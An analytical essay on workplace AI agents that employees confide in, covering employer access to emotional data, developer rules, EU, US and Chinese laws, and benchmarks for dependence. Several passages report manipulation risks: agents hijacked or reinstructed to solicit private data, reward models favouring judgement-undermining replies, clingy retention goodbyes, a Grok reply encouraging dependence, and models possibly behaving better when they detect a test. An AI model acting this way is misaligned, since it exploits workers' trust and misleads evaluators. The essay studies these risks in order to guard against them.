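### When the confidant reports to the boss

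Some employers offer emotional support through AI on purpose. In an article for The Conversation, summarised by UC Santa Barbara, Nelson Phillips, a professor of technology management, and Fares Ahmad, a doctoral candidate, write that since the shift to remote work there has been a spike in AI systems that analyse employees' emotional state, identify people in distress and offer them support. They ask what happens when an employer has access to this data, whether AI can give workers the support they need, and who is responsible if it goes wrong.

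Such a system could reach workers who would never ask for help or who are afraid of gossip. But it has to identify people in distress before it can offer them help, and the employer may then have a record of who they are. The same data can be used for very different purposes. An article from the University of Michigan School of Information describes an analysis by Karen Boyd and a colleague of patent applications for workplace technology that infers emotions. The applicants claimed that the technology would support employees' wellbeing and also help employers decide whom to promote or fire. Patent applications show what inventors hope to sell, which may be quite different from what employers do.

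Simpler systems are already in use. According to Tech Brew, the insurer MetLife has for years used AI that monitors call-centre workers' voices and shows them a picture of a coffee cup if they sound tired. Burger King has been testing a headset assistant, "Patty", that rates how friendly drive-through workers are. The coffee cup may be a kindness if only the worker sees it, but it becomes an assessment if her manager gets a monthly list of how often each worker was shown one.

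An agent that workers confide in would collect far more than tone of voice. Suppose Ruth tells a support agent that she has barely slept since her father fell ill, and her manager can see a summary. The manager is also choosing someone to run a large new contract. He might pass her over out of sympathy, without telling her why, and she would lose the chance to say she wants the work. He means her no harm, but he can't forget what he has read when he is responsible for both her welfare and the contract.

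An employer could also use the bond to get a worker to comply. An agent might ask Ruth to work on Saturday, saying it "knows how much she cares about the team". The Stanford entry quotes a similar case, in which a patient agrees to take a drug mainly to stay on good terms with the doctor. Ruth could refuse, as the patient could, but it would be awkward. None of this research documents an employer doing this.

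Reporting on groups instead of individuals would help. HRD's *Can AI really measure how your employees feel?* describes tools that scan one employee's face on a video call, and others that read a team's messages and report which department seems unhappiest. The department report exposes less, but in a small team it can still reveal one person's score. Say five people have an average stress score of 4 out of 10, for a total of 20. Ruth then goes on leave, and the other four average 3, for a total of 12. If their scores haven't changed, Ruth's was 8.

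### Outsiders and learned habits

An outsider who took control of an agent, or convincingly impersonated it, could use workers' trust in it to seek information or approvals. Zhan and colleagues made ordinary models ask users for private information by changing only the models' standing instructions, so the conversational part of such an attack may take little skill.

Attachment could help or hinder the attacker. Ruth might agree to an odd request because it seems to come from the agent she likes. But she might also know the agent's manner so well that an impostor sounds wrong to her, just as GPT-4o's successors sounded wrong to many of its users. That familiarity would protect her less if the attacker had taken over the real agent, because it could keep its usual manner.

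An agent can pick up manipulative habits without anyone attacking it. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial conversations, it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply more likely to undermine the user's own judgement. A language model trained to maximise these scores could learn to write such replies, much as models learn sycophancy. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the companion apps' clingy goodbyes came from training or from developers' instructions.

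Many of the definitions of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refer to what the manipulator intends, so it is debatable whether a habit that nobody intended counts as manipulation, though it could affect Ruth in the same way.

### Are attached people easier to influence?

Sharma and colleagues come closest to an answer, though they studied consumers. They examined conversations with at least a moderate risk of undermining the user's judgement and looked for signs that this had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. These signs became more common as users' attachment increased. Attachment and treating the AI as an authority were the two factors most strongly associated with them. The researchers suggest that attached users might put pleasing the AI ahead of their own interests.

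The association could have other explanations. Transcripts show what users did only if they come back and mention it, and attached users probably come back and tell the AI more. Claude Opus 4.5 rated both the attachment and the harm, so a dramatic conversation could have scored high on both. The harm was also rare. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs of actions at odds with their values appeared in about 1 in 5,600. Where users' beliefs were at risk, the users themselves most often sought out the distortion and built on it.

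Kirk and colleagues found slightly greater comfort with disclosure, and Reani and colleagues found lower perceived risk. Both findings fit the idea that attachment makes people easier to influence, but people can feel comfortable or safe with an agent without doing what it asks against their own interests.

The experiments by Zhan and by De Freitas also suggest that a manipulator may not need a bond, since both affected people within minutes. An employer that protected only its visibly attached staff would leave everyone else exposed, and would have to monitor people's feelings to identify them.

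### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to ban retention appeals. When a worker says she is finished, the agent should let her end the conversation. It can state plainly what work is unfinished, but it should never express sadness about her leaving, hint at something she will miss, or ask her to defend its contract. Even a companion app, Flourish, manages without manipulative goodbyes. An employer loses nothing by banning them and can write the ban into the vendor's contract.

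Workers also need to know who can read what they type, before they type it. Wilson (2026), in *Employees Are Forming Relationships With AI Agents at Work*, advises employers to make clear where confidentiality ends, and cites research in which only 22% of employees said their company had shared guidelines on responsible AI. A useful notice is specific:

> Your manager can't read this chat, but the security team can if it is investigating an incident. We delete chats after 30 days. You can talk to someone in confidence by calling the counselling service on the number below.

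Every sentence of the notice has to be true, and the agent must not promise more privacy than the notice does. Even a good notice has limits, since some of Zhan's participants thought a chatbot was asking for too much and answered anyway.

The notice could state the agent's aims, including any the employer has set, such as encouraging staff to use a new feature. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month to a chatbot with hidden goals for each conversation, then revealed the goals. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. Disenchantment might make a companion chatbot less enjoyable, but it would hardly make a procurement agent less useful.

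Notices don't remove the manager's conflict of interest, so an employer that offers emotional support should separate it from performance management. An outside counselling service could run the support and keep its own records. Managers would get no individual scores or summaries, only reports on groups large enough that no member can be identified. Employers should not use some kinds of emotion monitoring, and the European Union already bans some at work. With this separation, a manager may not learn that a worker is exhausted until she tells him, but he can still see that she has worked three weekends in a row and ask her about it.

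The main protection against outside attacks is to confirm unusual requests through another channel. Suppose the agent tells Ruth that Hartley has a new bank account and wants today's payment sent there. She should call Hartley on the number in the signed contract, not one that the agent gives her. Twenty five-minute calls a month would take less than two hours. Requests for passwords, new access rights or medical details need the same check, but a repeat order of gloves does not.

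The rule should apply to everyone and to every agent, however reliable. Ruth can then make the call because the procedure requires it, without having to decide that she distrusts an agent she likes.

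## What limits have companies and governments set?

Ruth's employer would have to adopt most of these safeguards voluntarily. Language model developers leave an agent's manner largely to the businesses that deploy it, and the companion-chatbot laws in California and New York exempt tools for work. The European Union is stricter about workplaces in one respect, since it bans some systems that infer employees' emotions.

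### Who can override OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions so that a model can resolve conflicts between them. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come second, followed by the instructions of the business that built the application, and then the user's requests. Guidelines come last, and a model can drop them if the context suggests that someone wants something else. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly overridden the guideline against swearing.

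Suppose Ruth's employer builds its procurement agent on an OpenAI model and instructs it to call itself Mia and ask staff how they are feeling. If Ruth asks it to stop, the agent may keep asking because the employer's instruction outranks hers, and she may never see that instruction. OpenAI gives businesses this latitude because it trusts that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. That reasoning doesn't fit an office well, since Ruth can't switch to another agent for her purchase orders.

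OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which rules a business can change. Tone and style are guidelines, which are the easiest to change. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI also counts avoiding sycophancy and showing "context-appropriate warmth" among its defaults, so an employer can override them to make its agent gushing.

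OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, in any deployment. In October 2025 it also added a section on respecting users' ties to other people. This appears to be a root rule, which employers cannot override. If so, Ruth's employer could have the agent call her a star every morning, but could not have it tell her that she doesn't need Tom.

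None of this is a guarantee for employers. OpenAI says the Model Spec is partly a target and that its released models don't fully follow it. Some of OpenAI's promises also cover only its consumer products. For example, it commits not to let customisation in ChatGPT override anything above the level of a guideline, but it only encourages administrators of company accounts to do the same.

OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the product that doesn't help the user. This matters to employers because it addresses the incentive behind the companion apps' clingy goodbyes. But the statement covers only OpenAI's own intentions, and a vendor that builds an agent on an OpenAI model may still want to increase usage.

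### Warmth without an inner life

Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour and policy at OpenAI, describes the manner the company wants ChatGPT to have in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025). She separates whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to people. OpenAI concentrates on the second question because it affects users most directly and social science can study it. How alive a model seems depends partly on choices developers make in training, such as which examples they reinforce and what tone they prefer.

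OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be warm and helpful without trying to form emotional bonds. ChatGPT can use familiar words such as "think" and "remember" and apologise for mistakes. It should not have a fictional backstory, romantic interests, a fear of death or a drive to preserve itself, because Jang expects these to invite unhealthy dependence.

A reader replied to Jang that OpenAI has no reason to interfere if the model is only code, and should let relationships develop if the model is capable of meaningful interaction. But OpenAI intervenes because of the effect on the person, which can be just as large if the model is only code. The reader's better argument was that many users are adults who understand what they are talking to and can decide for themselves. That argument is weaker at work, where the employer chooses the agent and may read the conversations.

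It is sometimes unclear whether a reply is just polite or implies an inner life. When someone asks ChatGPT how it is doing, it will probably answer "I'm doing well." Jang defends this as small talk and says that constant reminders that the user is talking to software become tiresome. She is probably right about the reminders. But a workplace agent can avoid both the reminder and the suggestion that it has feelings by answering, "Thanks for asking. Which order do you want to look at?"

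Jang is describing ChatGPT's default personality, and a business that writes its own instructions can replace it.

### Anthropic's rule against over-reliance

Anthropic guides Claude in its own apps with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. When Claude gained a memory feature in October 2025, people online shared an instruction for Claude to be especially careful not to let users become attached to or dependent on it. The wellbeing rules in the system prompts that Anthropic published in 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 do not include that instruction.

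The rule that arrived with the memory feature is missing from the main prompt, possibly because it came from a part that Anthropic doesn't publish. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5.1 about a different rule that he couldn't find in its published prompt. The model replied that its full instructions include extra blocks for whichever features are switched on, including memory, though models can be wrong about their own instructions.

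A similar rule did appear for a few months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 System Prompts* (2026), dated 9 June, stated that Claude does not want to foster over-reliance or encourage people to keep engaging with it. It told Claude never to thank someone merely for reaching out, never to ask anyone to keep talking, and to avoid repeating that it was willing to continue. These instructions would have ruled out the last line of the affectionate reply to Ruth, "I'm always here when you need me."

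The rule is missing from *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompts* (2026), dated 1 September, and from the October and November versions of *Claude Opus 5 System Prompts* (2026). Anthropic doesn't explain the change there. It may have decided that the rule was unnecessary, trained the newer models to behave this way without it, or moved it to an unpublished block. Outsiders can no longer point to a published line that forbids Claude from encouraging reliance, but the removal doesn't show that Claude now does so.

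All four prompts still instruct Claude not to ask users to stay when they are ready to end a conversation. An employer would want the same rule in its own agent.

The Opus 5 prompt also differs from the crisis reply suggested for Ruth, which asks whether she is in danger. If Claude suspects a crisis, the prompt instructs it to express concern and offer resources, and to avoid safety-assessment questions. An employer should ask clinicians to choose between these approaches before launch.

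None of these rules applies to an agent that an employer builds on Claude. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) states that the updates don't apply to the Claude API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own products. Such an employer has to write its own rules, though it could easily copy the June one. According to Willison, Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Cowork and Claude Code, its agents for office work and programming. Outsiders therefore know less about the rules for the products closest to a workplace agent than about those for Anthropic's consumer apps.

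### Microsoft sells a companion and a colleague

In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, published an essay called *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He argued that companies would soon be able to build AI that convincingly seems conscious, but that they should not build it. In his view, AI should present itself only as AI and avoid claiming feelings or experiences.

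Microsoft also promotes its consumer Copilot as an "AI companion". In October 2025 it gave Copilot an optional animated character called Mico, whose expressions change as the user talks.

These positions are compatible, since a companion can be friendly without claiming to be conscious. But people can become attached to software without thinking it is conscious, as Weizenbaum's secretary and many of GPT-4o's users suggest. A face that lights up when someone arrives invites a social response even if it never claims to be happy. Suleyman's rule would prevent some false beliefs about AI, but much of the attachment would remain.

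Microsoft sets stricter limits on AI at work. It blocks Copilot in Teams, its software for meetings and workplace chat, from answering questions about colleagues' emotions. For example, Copilot won't answer if Tom asks whether Ruth seemed upset when he rejected her plan.

Microsoft's *When AI joins the team* recommends that workplace agents not have human names, the pronouns "he" and "she", or pictures that look like real faces. It says an agent should have an icon and a name that describes its job, such as "Approval Management Agent", and should not say things like "I'm proud of you." In Microsoft's research, users noticed an agent's name before any other visual cue, and names such as "Alex" or "Mentor" could make them think they were dealing with a person.

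Microsoft also reports that human names and friendly visuals can inflate trust and lead people to overlook errors. It gives no sample sizes or figures, and the effects were less clear in experiments by Schimmelpfennig, Wiles and their colleagues. The advice on names is still sensible because it takes almost no effort to follow.

Some of the guidance is harder to reconcile with the rest. It suggests that designers could call an agent a "teammate" if it helps people collaborate, and that agents for coaching or work involving empathy can have more personality than those for technical tasks. Workers are probably most likely to confide in a coaching agent, so extra personality could do the most harm there. The guidance also recommends letting users adjust an agent's tone and style, which made a chatbot seem more human in the experiment by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues.

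Microsoft wrote these principles for its own product teams and offers them as tips to other designers. A customer that gives its agent a human name such as Alex goes against the advice, but the guidance sets no penalty. An employer that wants to bind a supplier to the advice has to put it in the contract.

### What employers do

There is far more advice about workers' emotional attachment to AI than evidence of employers acting on it. The law firm Fisher Phillips published early advice in 2024, after OpenAI warned that people might become emotionally attached to ChatGPT's new voice. It recommends that employers train staff in the limits of AI, keep people working together, offer mental health support, and ask managers to watch for signs of attachment.

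The signs include giving the AI a name, calling it a friend, defending it against criticism, turning to it for comfort, and getting upset when it breaks down. The firm cites a South Korean office where a delivery robot fell down a flight of stairs. The workers were so despondent that management decided not to replace it.

Several of these signs would flag people who are fine, including the claims handler who nicknames her agent and eats lunch with her colleagues. In Hadley and Wright's survey, 28% of regular users described AI in human-like terms. If the same were true of 1,000 employees who regularly use an agent, a manager who applied the first two signs literally could flag as many as 280 of them. Anger at a broken agent is an even poorer sign, because the employee may only be worried about a deadline.

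Asking managers to look for attachment to the agent also gives them sensitive information about people they assess. The firm's other suggestions avoid this problem, because an employer can offer every employee counselling and an explanation of the agent's limits without judging who is too attached to it.

An employer can also ban companion apps from work devices. This may be reasonable for security, since an employee who confides in Replika could mention a client. But it would do little to prevent dependence, because she can still use the app on her own phone, and the ban wouldn't affect the agent her employer supplies.

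The clearest evidence suggests that companies are making AI agents more human-like rather than less. Nearly a quarter of the managers surveyed by Wiles and colleagues said their company lists AI agents on its organization charts. Written guidance seems to be uncommon, judging by research that Wilson cites, and it may well cover data security and accuracy but not relationships.

### The main laws

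| Rule | Date | What it does | Does it cover workplace agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: manipulation | Applies since 2 February 2025 | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Yes |
| EU AI Act: emotions at work | Applies since 2 February 2025 | Bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Yes, but mainly if it uses biometric data such as voices or faces |
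| New York's companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human, and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Not if a business uses the system solely for internal purposes or employee productivity |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Requires disclosure if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, a procedure for suicidal thoughts, and extra protection for minors | Not if the bot is used only for purposes such as a business's operations or productivity |
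| China's measures on human-like interactive AI | Draft published in December 2025 | Would stop providers designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence | Probably not, if the agent is only for a company's own staff |

Violating the state laws can be expensive. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and in California someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

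### How firm are the American exemptions?

California's exemption depends on the word "only". Suppose Ruth's employer supplies the procurement agent, and Ruth also confides in it every evening. The employer would say that it uses the agent only for its operations. Ruth's lawyer could reply that the agent also meets her social needs. The statute doesn't make clear whether the exemption depends on the employer's purpose or the worker's actual use.

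The employer's position looks stronger in New York, because Ruth's evening conversations still take place on an internal system. New York also exempts systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help. A vendor's sales material could therefore affect whether the law applies, regardless of how the agent behaves.

Both exemptions become harder to claim if the employer deliberately offers companionship. A company that introduces an agent as a friend for lonely remote staff can hardly argue that the agent is used "only" for operations or productivity. New York's exemption for "internal purposes" could still cover such an agent, which seems strange for a law about companions.

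### What the European rules leave out

The EU's ban on manipulation has no exemption for work, but it covers only techniques that substantially impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A goodbye that hints at "one more thing" and keeps Ruth at her desk for another 82 seconds would almost certainly not qualify, though an agent that exploited her fondness for it to get her to take out a ruinous loan might.

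A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Attachment to the agent isn't on that list. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on inferring emotions at work is easier to break. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission says a call centre would break it by using webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The Commission interprets the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly, and would not let even a well-meaning employer use it to detect burnout or depression.

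The AI Act treats tiredness as a physical state, not an emotion, so its ban might not cover the system that shows call-centre workers a coffee cup when they sound tired. The ban probably would cover a version that responded when they sounded sad.

For workplace agents, the most important gap in the ban is text. The Commission reads the ban as covering emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. Ruth's words aren't biometric data, so an agent could summarise her mood from her messages without breaking this ban, even though she may have told it far more in writing than her voice would reveal. European data protection law still limits what her employer can do with the summary.

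### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive AI on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft covered services that imitate human personality and communication and interact emotionally with the public in China. Coverage therefore depends partly on how a service behaves, whereas New York's exemptions depend on how a business uses or markets the system.

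The draft dealt with dependence much more directly than the American laws. Providers could not design their services to replace social contact or induce dependence. They had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and could not obstruct people who wanted to leave an emotional companionship service. They also had to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and step in if someone showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction.

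Chinese regulators appear to have finalised the measures in spring 2026, to take effect that July. An employer with an agent in China should check the final text, since the details may have changed.

The duty to assess users' emotions would be awkward in an office. A provider can't judge how dependent Ruth is without analysing what she writes, and if the agent belongs to her employer, the people who decide her pay could see the result. A European employer that assessed her emotions from her voice would probably be breaking the law.

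### The case for covering general-purpose systems

Shi and colleagues think laws such as SB 243 protect the wrong group of people. They accept that California's definition of a companion chatbot is fairly broad, but want it to clearly cover general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They think regulators should look at what a system does in practice, because people often come to rely on AI emotionally while using it for something else.

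In a nationally representative US survey, about 25% of users said they had turned to AI for emotional support. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations in which ChatGPT had presented itself as his closest confidant. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, so the case shows that serious harm isn't confined to companion apps. It is weak evidence about adults who use an agent for purchasing.

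Shi and colleagues also object that existing laws regulate one conversation at a time. A law can require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI, and the chatbot can comply in every conversation while its user gradually stops confiding in friends. They would require companies to warn new users that this may happen, stop rewarding emotional conversations for the engagement they produce, and occasionally prompt users to share their worries with someone they know. They would also require large platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with less human contact.

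The proposal on engagement is the easiest to apply at work. An employer can refuse to pay for the agent by the message, and can choose not to count time spent with it as a measure of success. It is harder to justify warning every new employee that the agent may reduce their preference for human company, because the evidence is a 28-day trial in which people who kept to non-personal topics hardly changed.

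### The case for exempting work tools

That result is also the best argument for exempting workplace agents. If work conversations don't shift people's preferences, applying companion rules to these agents would burden millions of workers to protect the few who confide in one. Most vendors of workplace agents also have less to gain from long conversations than makers of companion apps do, and employers already have duties to their staff under employment and safety law.

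Applying New York's rules for AI companions to workplace agents would cause many pointless interruptions. A worker who kept one conversation with an invoice agent open through an eight-hour day would be reminded at the start, after three hours and after six that the agent is not a person. Over 220 working days, that comes to 660 reminders.

Some proposals would also require surveillance. Shi and colleagues propose sending notices when conversations turn emotional, which would require software to examine everything workers type. In the hypothetical office where 70 of 20,000 conversations a month were for comfort, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would send 63 correct notices and about 1,000 mistaken ones. Workers would soon ignore the notices. If the software logged them, the employer would also have a list of people who might be unhappy.

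The argument is weaker for an agent with an open text box and no limit on topics. In the 28-day trial, people who could talk about anything shifted towards AI almost as much as those with personal topics. Developers also let businesses change an agent's tone, so an exemption based only on purpose would let an employer supply an agent that expresses affection for staff all day, yet have fewer legal duties than the maker of a companion app.

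A better exemption would depend on behaviour as well as purpose. A work tool would stay exempt unless its maker or the employer designed or instructed it to profess affection, discourage people from leaving, or start conversations about their private lives. Regulators could check this from the agent's instructions and tests with invented users, without reading what workers type. Ruth's procurement agent would stay exempt even if she confided in it, because nobody had built it to invite that. "Mia" would not be exempt, because its instructions include asking staff every morning how they feel.

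Lawyers would argue about borderline cases, such as an agent that asks whether someone is back from sick leave so that it can reassign her orders. The rule would also miss dependence that grows without any encouragement. But employers whose agents are already plain would have to do very little to comply, and other employers would have a reason to rewrite their agents' instructions.

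## How can a company test whether its agent fosters dependence?

A company can test its agent with invented conversations before release, monitor what workers type to it afterwards, or give different versions to different teams and compare the results. Invented conversations show how the agent behaves but not how people respond. Monitoring covers real workers, but it raises many false alarms and intrudes on their privacy. Comparing versions can show whether the agent's manner changes what workers do, though detecting a small change takes thousands of people. Researchers built most of the existing tools for consumer chatbots, so a company would have to adapt them.

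### Scoring a single reply

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark of 368 test messages from imaginary users who treat a chatbot as a companion. The messages are based on 53 detailed Reddit posts and cover 31 behaviours, such as naming the AI or preferring it to people. The model under test answers each message once, and another model, Qwen-3, rates each reply as low, medium or high on eight traits.

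Four of the traits reinforce companionship: agreeing too readily, expressing human feelings, prolonging the conversation, and presenting AI as better than people. The other four maintain boundaries: suggesting human company, admitting that the AI can't replace a professional, mentioning that it is a program, and declining to take on a human role.

One of the messages closely resembles Ruth's, since the user calls the chatbot "the only one who truly understands me". The affectionate reply to Ruth, which condemned Tom and promised always to be there, would probably score high on all four companionship traits. The bounded reply would score on two of the boundary traits, because it mentions that the agent is software and asks whom she could talk to. The cold reply would also score well, and none of the eight traits measures how dismissive it is. A company that used only these scores could choose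 the coldest agent, so it needs a separate check for kindness.

All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested showed companionship traits more often than boundary traits. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship, but among the least likely to set boundaries when users disclosed problems such as anxiety. An average over all 368 messages would hide this difference. Longer replies were also more likely to show any of the traits, so a company comparing two agents should check whether one simply writes longer replies.

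### Longer conversations

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which one language model plays a user and talks to the model under test for five exchanges. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues ran 960 of these conversations per model and looked for 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have a body or expressing empathy. For nine of the 14, at least half of the cases first appeared after the opening exchange, so a single-message test would have missed them. The behaviours were most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching, and less frequent in those about careers or planning. This is mildly reassuring for workplace agents, although the models tested date from 2024.

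The researchers also checked their test on people. They randomly assigned 1,101 adults to chat with a version of Google's Gemini that showed either many or few of the behaviours. People rated the version that showed many 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other 3.25. The test therefore predicts how human an agent seems, but the researchers did not measure attachment.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that puts the model under more pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users who started with something ordinary, such as a homework question, and grew steadily more attached over up to 12 exchanges. In comparison conversations, the same users stayed detached. A judge model scored each of the tested model's replies from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the bond.

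Some users treated the AI as a person, professed affection and handed over their decisions, all in the same conversation. Six of the eight models encouraged these users significantly more than they encouraged detached users, and the exceptions were both Claude models. One user received this reply from a version of xAI's Grok: "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, so an employer's choice of supplier probably matters more than the size of the model it buys.

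These scores depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, scored 52% of replies as 0, while a second judge, GPT-5.2, scored only 9% as 0. Six models became significantly more encouraging under combined pressure by the main judge's scores, but only four did by the second judge's. The judges also disagreed on 10 of 24 narrower comparisons, but they ranked the eight models in almost the same order. A company can therefore use a test like this to choose between agents, but a pass mark such as "below 0.5" means little unless the company specifies the judge.

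People should also check a sample of the scores. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed some of an AI judge's verdicts on simulated conversations. In 83.3% of cases, most of the experts agreed with the judge, so by their standard it was wrong about one time in six.

### Scripts for an office

A model can answer an ordinary message differently because of what a user has already confided. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) sent models equally personal messages after different conversations and found significant differences in 119 of 832 comparisons (14%) in *Beyond Small Talk*. In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then returned to practical questions about a project. When the user later needed to find the project's marking guide, the model gave advice on what to do if searching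 for it started another attack. Some people would find that considerate, but others would regret having mentioned the attacks.

Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with people who had given emotional support in recorded conversations. All eight scored higher than the people on excessive agreement and on prolonging the conversation.

A company's own test scripts should therefore include workers who confide in the agent and then go back to work. Ruth might mention her father's illness and then ask for three quotes for gloves. The company should test the finished agent, with its instructions, memory and tools, because a benchmark score for the underlying model doesn't cover what the company has added.

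It should also run the scripts many times. If an agent gives a clingy reply in one conversation out of 100, a test of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of missing the problem. With 300 conversations, the chance falls to about 5%.

Even a thorough test can miss problems. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would at work, although Singh and colleagues saw no sign that their model had detected one. And a simulated user cannot become attached to the agent, so the company still has to find out how its staff feel.

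### Asking workers

The obvious test is a questionnaire. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) developed one, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*. They interviewed 52 people in China who had emotional relationships with AI, wrote statements based on the interviews, and tested the statements on 673 Chinese users with an average age of 23. The final version has 20 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

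The statements fall into four groups of five. Emotional realism is the sense that the AI's care is genuine. Separation anxiety is distress at losing the AI or being misunderstood by it. Emotional investment means confiding in the AI and comforting it. Romantic intimacy covers affection, fantasy and sex.

People who saw their AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23 on the scale, those who saw it as a confidant averaged 3.59, and those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative averaged 4.17. Chen and colleagues warn that purely practical users may score too low for the scale to distinguish between them. Many workers probably use AI this way, though an average of 2.23 still leaves some room for lower scores.

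Several statements would mean something different in an office:

| HAABI statement, paraphrased | Problem at work | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| I get angry or upset when the AI fails to understand me | Anyone with a deadline might agree | I feel hurt when the agent's replies are brief or impersonal |
| I share my joy with the AI when I finish a task | Reporting a finished task may be part of the job | When something goes well, I tell the agent before I tell anyone else |
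| I would be heartbroken if an update made the AI forget me | Losing saved work is also upsetting | I would miss this agent even if a new one did the same work equally well |
| I start sexual conversations with the AI | An employer has no business asking | None |

The rewritten questionnaire would be new, so the company would need to test it on workers before trusting the results. Chen and colleagues worked out the four groups of statements using only the 474 people who already had some emotional relationship with an AI. There is also no established score above which a worker has a problem.

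HAABI also measures attachment, not emotional dependence. The claims handler who is fond of her agent but still eats lunch with her colleagues could score quite high. To tell her apart from the man who can't face his inbox alone, the company would have to ask whether the agent has replaced conversations with other people, and whether workers can still do their jobs when the agent is down. Staff are unlikely to answer honestly if their manager can see the results, so an outside researcher should collect the answers.

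### Detecting dependence in real conversations

A company can monitor workers' conversations with a detector, usually another language model, that looks for signs of dependence. This avoids relying on what workers say about themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, published in November 2026, tested detectors like these on 114 chat histories that 110 users of Replika and Character.AI donated.

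Human annotators marked 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as seeking comfort from the AI or letting it decide whether a feeling was justified. They marked harms separately. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the chat histories, but visible harm appeared in only 10.5%. An employer that treated every sign of overreliance as harm would therefore be wrong most of the time, even among users of companion apps. Five histories contained 61% of the messages marked for overreliance, so a rise in the number of such messages could come from one or two people.

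The researchers then tested whether three openly available models could detect the same 14 behaviours. The models met the required standard for 12 of them in at least one setup. The researchers' standard included a score of at least 0.70 on F1, the measure that Wiles and colleagues used for managers. The models never detected the two rarest behaviours, which were returning compulsively to the AI (one example) and having no need to talk to anyone else (five examples). The second of these is the closest to emotional dependence.

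The list of harms may also fit the workplace poorly. The researchers based it on literature that excluded studies of workplace relationships, because companion chatbots don't usually play workplace roles.

### Why most flags would be wrong

The test sets contained one message with the behaviour for every four without it. Severe attachment is much rarer than that in ordinary use, so a flag there is more likely to be a false alarm than it was in the tests.

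Suppose a detector flags 90% of conversations that show severe attachment (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity). If one conversation in five showed severe attachment, as in the test sets, about 96% of the detector's flags would be right.

Now suppose the company runs the detector on 1.2 million conversations, and 1 in 1,200 shows severe attachment, the rate Anthropic found among consumers. There are 1,000 real cases, and the detector finds 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,199,000 conversations, which makes 11,990 false alarms. Only 900 of the 12,890 flags, or about 7%, are correct.

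The detector is as good as before, but there are now so many ordinary conversations that its occasional mistakes on them outnumber the real cases. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,300 ordinary conversations.

If each worker has 200 conversations a month with the agent and the errors fall at random, a 1% false-positive rate per conversation means the detector would wrongly flag 87% of unattached workers at least once a month. *From Reliance to Overreliance* recommends acting on recurring patterns rather than isolated signals. That would help, but a company that waited for three flags in a month would still pick out about a third of unattached workers. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on people whose ordinary way of writing confuses the detector, such as someone who calls everybody "darling". She would be flagged every month, and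 her colleagues would be flagged less often than if the errors were random.

### Privacy and group totals

If a company had someone read all 12,890 flagged conversations to weed out the mistakes, the work would take more than 1,000 hours at five minutes per conversation. The reader would also go through 11,990 conversations with no severe attachment, some of them very private.

The researchers warn that safety monitoring can become surveillance. They think more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that an automated flag alone should never justify a drastic one. At work, telling a manager would surely count as drastic. Nobody in the company should therefore receive individual flags, except under the separate arrangements for a worker who may be in danger.

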